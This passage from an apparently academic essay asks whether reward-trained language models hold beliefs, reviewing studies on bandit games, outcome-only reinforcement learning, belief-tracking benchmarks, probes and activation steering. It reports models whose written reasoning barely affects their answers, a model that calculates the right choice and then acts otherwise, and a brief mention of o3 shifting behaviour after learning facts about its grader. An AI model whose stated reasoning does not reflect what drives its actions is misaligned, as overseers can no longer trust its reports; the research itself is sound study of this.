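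On the historical reading, the size of the change matters even less, because content depends on why training kept or strengthened a state. Biologists think feathers may first have spread because they kept animals warm, and selection later favoured them for flight. Feathers could begin to acquire the second function before their shape had changed much. Similarly, pretraining may strengthen a state because it helps predict text about code. That state could acquire the function of tracking a program if rewards later strengthen its use because the resulting edits work.

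This reply does not cover a state that the base model already used in the same way. Suppose such a state guided the model's edits before training, but only one attempt in ten used it and succeeded, and training raises this to nine in ten. On the dispositional reading, the state's content cannot come from the later rewards, because the edits it caused already succeeded under the same condition. Yue and colleagues' results suggest that many states may be like this. Greater reliability might still matter to whether the state counts as a belief, since we expect beliefs to guide action regularly, but it would not supply the state's content.

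A defender of the historical reading could say that the state's content still changed, from something about text to something about the program, because training now strengthened it for a new reason. This is consistent, but it requires that pretraining had not already selected the state for tracking the program. If a model needs to track the number of pieces to predict what a program prints, much as Othello-GPT had to track the board to predict moves, then the state may have had that function from the start, and rewards would only add a second reason why it persisted.

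The argument from thinness therefore weakens the claim that a model's beliefs come from rewards more than it weakens the claim that a reward-trained model has beliefs. On the dispositional reading, it can even support attributing beliefs to base models. If a trained model believes that the line has four pieces, and training only made it act on the relevant state more often, then the base model probably believed it too.

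A model can become much more capable without its states representing anything new. Wang and colleagues' models learned to solve whole chains of calculations, but the states that guided each calculation could have represented the same things before and after training.

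## Whether reward-trained models act on what they represent

According to success semantics, a state is a belief because of the actions it leads to. Researchers can therefore test whether a state in a reward-trained model affects the model's actions as a belief would.

Researchers can check whether a model's internal state causes its action. Suppose the sentence "the jar holds salt" runs through Anna's head, but she always reaches for the nearest jar. We then can't learn what the sentence represents from her successes.

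The state should also help with different goals, since Whyte's principle applies to any desire. If it helps only with the task that training rewarded, it may be just a step in a routine.

Finally, changing the state should change behaviour in the way its supposed content predicts. If Anna believes a jar holds salt and we persuade her that it holds sugar, she should stop adding the contents to soup and start adding them to tea. If she only cooked worse, that would not show that she had believed anything about salt.

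A model could pass all three tests even if reward training contributed nothing. To attribute its success to reward training, researchers have to test the same model before and after that training, ideally starting from a base model. In practice, they usually start from a model already tuned to follow instructions. The comparison then shows what further reward training adds to such a model, but not how a reward-trained model differs from a pure text predictor.

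### Writing the right answer and doing something else

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested whether models act on conclusions they have just written down. In the game they used, the model has 50 presses on a row of coloured buttons to collect as much reward as it can. Each button gives random rewards around its own hidden average.

A standard method for such games, called UCB (upper confidence bound), scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks each time that button is pressed. An untried button has an infinite score, so the method tries every button once before pressing any button twice.

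The researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 27B to calculate the scores and then press the button with the highest score. Its calculations identified the right button 87 per cent of the time. But even after a correct calculation, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58 per cent of the time (64 per cent according to the paper's introduction), and the button with the highest score only 21 per cent of the time. These two buttons can differ only while some button is still untried. In a typical failure, the model works out that it should try yellow next but again presses red, the best button it has tried so far.

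The state behind the written conclusion causes some words, but it doesn't control which button the model presses, so we can't infer the state's content from the success of the press. The prompt told the model to maximize its total reward, and when the researchers made it try every button at the start, it played almost as well as UCB. This counts against the objection that the model believes what it wrote and simply prefers a safe reward. The model could apparently act on what it knew about buttons it had tried, but not on the fact that it hadn't tried one.

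Schmied and colleagues then used rewards from the game to train instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Both played better. The smaller one went from trying about four of the ten buttons to trying about five. It also tended to repeat whichever press appeared most often in the record of the game, even if that button gave low rewards, a habit that probably came from predicting text. When the record contained up to ten repetitions, training cut these presses from 70 to 35 per cent. The habit persisted when there were many more repetitions.

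They conclude that reward training narrows the gap between knowing and doing. The evidence is indirect, because they measured the gap in the 27-billion-parameter model but trained the two smaller ones. They observed that the trained models played better, not that the button a model pressed agreed more closely with its calculation. Imitation also worked at least as well as reward. The 2-billion-parameter model played about as well as a UCB program after learning from 32,000 of the program's games with the ordinary next-token loss.

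### Whether written reasoning affects the answer

A model's reasoning can also agree with its answer without having influenced that answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) introduces two measures to find out how often this happens after RLVR.

Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) measures whether the model's answer depends on the text it wrote first. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each token in turn and make the model answer at once. Then they calculate

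CIR = average over k of JS(pₖ, p_T)

Here pₖ is the probability of the model's original answer given only the first k tokens of its reasoning, and p_T is the probability given all of them. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. CIR is zero if the answer is equally probable before and after the reasoning.

Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether someone else could get the answer from the reasoning. The researchers delete the answer from the text and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if that model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise.

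One study applied RLVR to an instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40 puzzle and calculation tasks. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks CIR ended below 0.1, which suggests that the model's answer was practically fixed before it began to write. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. In a task about rearranging a matrix, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague restatement of the instructions.

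Yu and colleagues also trained the model to answer without written reasoning. It then did about as well as it did with written reasoning, or slightly better, on tasks where both measures had ended low, but about 18 percentage points worse on tasks where either measure had ended high.

These are before-and-after comparisons of one model, so we can attribute the changes to RLVR. We should expect such changes, because a reward that depends only on the final answer doesn't encourage the model to use its reasoning if it can succeed without it. Other training can encourage this. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, the researchers first trained the model on 64 worked explanations by OpenAI's o3-mini. CIR then reached about 0.4 during RLVR, compared with about 0.05 without the explanations. Adding CIR or SR to the reward also raised both measures, with no loss of accuracy.

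A low CIR is a reason not to treat the written reasoning as the belief that guided the answer. It isn't conclusive, because a model that finds the answer in the first tenth of its text and spends the rest checking it would also have a CIR of at most 0.1. Even when the written reasoning didn't guide the answer, some internal state caused it, and that state may well have represented the matrix correctly.

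Written reasoning probably matters more when a problem is too hard to solve without it. On competition mathematics, replacing a few of a base model's tokens recovered most of the gain from training, so the text affected those answers. In the button game, the 2-billion-parameter model trained with rewards but without written reasoning barely matched the untrained model that wrote out its reasoning.

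### The same belief with different stakes

A state that serves many goals should guide a model's choices whatever the model stands to gain or lose. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests this by asking a model about the same uncertain fact in 16 ways. Three of the prompts ask how likely something is, and 13 ask for a decision. The facts are whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the deduction game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment had the higher average result, with 500 cases of each.

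Some of the decisions are bets that win r points if the event is real and lose one point if it isn't. Such a bet is worth taking when the probability is above

t = 1 / (r + 1)

Suppose a model assigns a 25 per cent probability to a patient having kidney disease. It should refuse the bet when r is 2, because the threshold is then 33 per cent, and accept it when r is 4, because the threshold is then 20 per cent. Other prompts present the same choice by giving the threshold directly or by describing a missed case as r times as bad as a false alarm.

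Smolin and Wilder then fit a statistical model in which one hidden number per case, interpreted as a degree of belief, accounts for all 16 responses apart from random variation. They inferred this number from some of a language model's responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered between 80 and 95 per cent of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They were also accurate for a way of presenting the choice, and an area, that the researchers had left out when fitting the statistical model. In the best models, the response to one plain question about the probability provided over 90 per cent of the predictive power.

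Less capable models were less consistent. They often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt described the choice as a bet, even though the stakes were equivalent.

The method also extends success semantics to partial beliefs, which Dokic and Engel excluded. It can do this because a series of choices with different stakes can show how likely someone thinks something is. Ramsey himself proposed measuring degrees of belief by bets.

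However, the goals in this study differ more in their stakes than in kind. By contrast, a doctor's belief that a patient has kidney disease affects both which drugs she prescribes and what she tells the family. The hidden number is part of the researchers' statistics, and they did not look for a matching state inside the model. An interpretationist doesn't need one, because on that view predicting behaviour well is enough for belief, but Whyte's principle requires a state that causes the behaviour. A common internal cause is the natural explanation of such consistent choices, but the study doesn't identify one.

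Smolin and Wilder's study also does not show what reward contributed. They compared finished models from several developers, ordered by general ability, and did not test any of them before and after reward-based training. The more capable models probably had more of every kind of training.

The study provides some evidence that written reasoning can affect a belief. The researchers had two models reason about a case several times, and after each piece of reasoning they asked repeatedly for a probability. About half of the variation in a model's answers about a case depended on which piece of reasoning it had written.

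### Rewarding outcomes and rewarding beliefs

In some interactive tasks, researchers can observe what a model takes to be true at each step and reward it for being right as well as for succeeding. The two rewards have different implications for success semantics.

In *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025), the model updates a written belief after each move, which is a short summary of what it knows. It then chooses its next move from this summary and the instructions, without seeing the earlier moves. The design therefore ensures that the written belief affects the action.

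When the researchers tried this with frontier models, performance often fell, and they traced much of the drop to errors in the summaries. In a code-breaking game, for example, a model might wrongly conclude that the secret code had no repeated characters. The error carried over into later summaries and the model wasted turns, as we would expect if it acted on what it had written.

They then trained an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to find a three-character code. In one version, the reward depended only on how quickly the model found the code. In another, the model also received a reward of 1 whenever its summary listed exactly the characters still possible at each position. They ran a similar comparison on a task in which the model questions a simulated user and then writes a program. There, the extra reward depended on how well the model could reconstruct the user's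 last reply from its summary.

Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, reward changes in a model's confidence instead of written summaries. In their method, ΔBelief-RL, a model plays Twenty Questions, and after each reply the training program measures the probability b that the model gives to the secret word. The extra reward for turn t is

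0.1 × log(bₜ / bₜ₋₁)

or zero if the probability fell. A question that raises the probability from 0.1 to 1 per cent earns about 0.23. Unlike a reward for accurately stated confidence, this doesn't require the model to report its confidence at all.

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, keep the outcome reward but change which parts of an attempt count in training. A model that loses track of the evidence may keep asking useless questions until it fails, and ordinary training then penalises its good early questions too. They prove that, under certain assumptions, these early questions receive negative credit on average if the useless ending is long enough. Their method cuts the attempt off where the model seems to have lost track, which in a number-guessing game is when it guesses a number that earlier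 replies have ruled out.

| Task | Before this reward training | Reward for outcomes only | With help aimed at beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a code, wrong guesses (Lidayan and colleagues) | 14.1 | 10.8 | 9.0 |
| Writing a program, tests passed (Lidayan and colleagues) | 26.4% | 45.5% | 47.9% |
| Twenty Questions, games won (Auzina and colleagues) | 13.3% | 24.4% | 33.7% |
| Guessing a number, games won (Zou and colleagues) | 20.9% | 61.3% | 91.4% |

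Rewarding outcomes alone produced about half to nine-tenths of the total improvement on these tasks. But on another of Zou and colleagues' tasks, it reduced the score from 27.7 to 12.0, while the version that cut attempts short reached 32.7.

Better results also don't prove that a model's beliefs improved. After outcome training, the 4-billion-parameter model won 11 percentage points more games of Twenty Questions, but its confidence in the right word rose during a game about as slowly as before. It rose noticeably faster only when training included the extra reward. A 1.7-billion-parameter model won more games with either reward, but neither clearly changed how its confidence developed.

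*Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that states, before each action, which of a set of facts it takes to be true, such as that a key is in a box. If the agent opens the box and finds it empty, the belief counts as wrong. The agent receives an extra reward equal to the share of its checkable beliefs that the next observation supports. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, it succeeded 93.2 per cent of the time, compared with 72.8 per cent for ordinary GRPO. Part of the gain may come from a second change, which is to compare actions only with others that the agent took while holding the same beliefs.

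Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) go furthest, in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, by rewarding only the belief. The two tasks in their benchmark, BeliefTrack, are working out a hidden rule about numbers and finding the fault in an electrical circuit. In one circuit, the possible faults are a dead battery, an open switch, and a break or a short circuit in either of two resistors. A reading shows that current is flowing, which rules out the battery and the switch. A second reading shows no current through the first resistor, so either that resistor is broken or the other has short-circuited. A third shows a voltage across the first resistor, so that resistor must be broken.

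After each reading, the model lists the faults that are still possible. Its reward is the number of faults that appear both in its list and in the correct one, divided by the number that appear in either. If it lists two faults when only one of them is still possible, its reward is one half.

BeliefTrack counts three kinds of failure: changing a correct list when new evidence adds nothing, leaving the list unchanged after a correction, and being swayed by irrelevant remarks, such as an appeal to authority. A case counts as a failure if the model fails on any of three attempts. By this standard, an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model failed 97 to 99 per cent of the time before training. Training with reward reduced failures by 70.9 per cent on average across two models, whereas instructions to track the evidence carefully helped only a little and sometimes made things worse.

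The comparison with the untrained models shows that reward caused the improvement, but the models were rewarded for correct lists. Xu and colleagues therefore don't show that rewarding successful action would have produced the same improvement. In BeliefTrack, the model doesn't repair the circuit or choose the next reading, so it takes no further action that its list could guide.

Rewards for beliefs provide limited evidence about success semantics. When a program compares a model's list of faults with the correct list, the designers have already decided what the list means, and the rewarded action is writing it. Improvements from outcome reward alone are better evidence for the theory, because then nobody tells the model what to represent.

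Rewards for beliefs have a larger role under the historical reading, because a reward that goes up when the model's beliefs match the evidence is a more direct way to select states for carrying information than a reward at the end of the task.

### Transfer to other tasks

If training teaches a model only what to do in one task, the states that training strengthens may serve only that task's goal. Evidence that the benefits carry over to other tasks would count against this.

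The 70.9 per cent figure from BeliefTrack includes tests on the task that a model had not trained on. The reported reductions in failures average about 86.5 per cent on the training task and about 55 per cent on the other. Training also made the models better at ignoring irrelevant remarks, although they had seen none during training. For the 7-billion-parameter model that trained on number rules, the rate of failures of this kind fell from 97 to 20 per cent on that task and from 97 to 35 per cent on circuits.

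Auzina and colleagues tested their Twenty Questions models on solving a murder mystery, guessing a city and diagnosing a customer's problem. The 4-billion-parameter model trained with an extra reward for confidence in the right answer beat the one trained only on outcomes by 28.5, 12.6 and 11.1 percentage points respectively. These differences measure the effect of the extra reward, not of rewarding success.

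Lidayan and colleagues provide a narrower example of reward on outcomes alone. They trained their code-finding models on digits and tested them on letters in a longer game, so memorised codes can't explain the drop from 14.1 to 10.8 wrong guesses.

The new tasks all involve narrowing down possibilities from evidence, so results on them don't show whether reward for mathematics changes how a model acts on beliefs about kidney disease. The model also transfers an ability to form and use beliefs rather than any particular belief, since the belief that the first resistor is broken is of no use in a murder mystery. Transfer makes it more plausible that training strengthened a general link between evidence and action, but to test whether one belief serves many goals, researchers still have to vary the goal while keeping the facts the same, as Smolin and Wilder did.

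### Reading and changing internal signals

Even when a model is right, its written statements may not be a good guide to what it represents. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that instruction-tuned models often state high confidence in wrong answers. Researchers therefore train probes to predict from a model's internal states whether its answer is correct.

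*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) found that such probes worked much better on a reasoning model than on a similar model without this training. But the reasoning model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a smaller model distilled from R1. If its signal of correctness is real, imitation was enough to produce it. This fits the dispositional reading, on which a student model can share its teacher's beliefs.

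*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) points out that the problems in that study were public before developers trained the models, so the probe may partly have detected memorised answers.

*Right Makes Might* (2026) found that, in models trained with reinforcement learning, a model's internal states became similar at one particular token across its correct attempts at a problem, even though its reasoning had taken different paths. But correct attempts at the same problem normally share an answer, so the similarity might reflect that answer rather than a representation of being right.

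To find out whether a model uses such a signal, researchers have to change its internal state and see how its behaviour changes. Xu and colleagues did this with BeliefTrack. They collected prompts that the reward-trained model got right and the original got wrong, and averaged the difference between the two models' internal states just before they answered. When they added this difference to the original model's internal state on new prompts, its failures fell by 46.1 per cent on average, with no change to its parameters. The reductions ranged from 49 to 92 per cent on number rules but from 13 to 24 per cent on circuits.

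This shows that the change affects behaviour, but not that it has a particular content. The researchers added the same difference whichever fault the circuit had, so the difference can't have represented that the first resistor was broken, and probably changed how the model used the evidence. A stricter test would copy a state from a run in which the first resistor is broken into a run in which the second is broken, and see whether the model names the first. If the model could also choose repairs, it should replace the first resistor and fail to fix the circuit. An experiment on a reward-trained model that taught o3 contrasting facts about its grader comes closer to this standard, because the model's behaviour changed in the direction expected from each fact.

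Since the added difference could not supply the answer, the original model must already have had much of the information it needed. Xu and colleagues found other signs of this when they asked the models to rank all the possible faults. The original model sometimes ranked a correct fault first and then left it off its list. Reward training made this mismatch less common, so it worked partly by making the model's answers reflect what it had already worked out.
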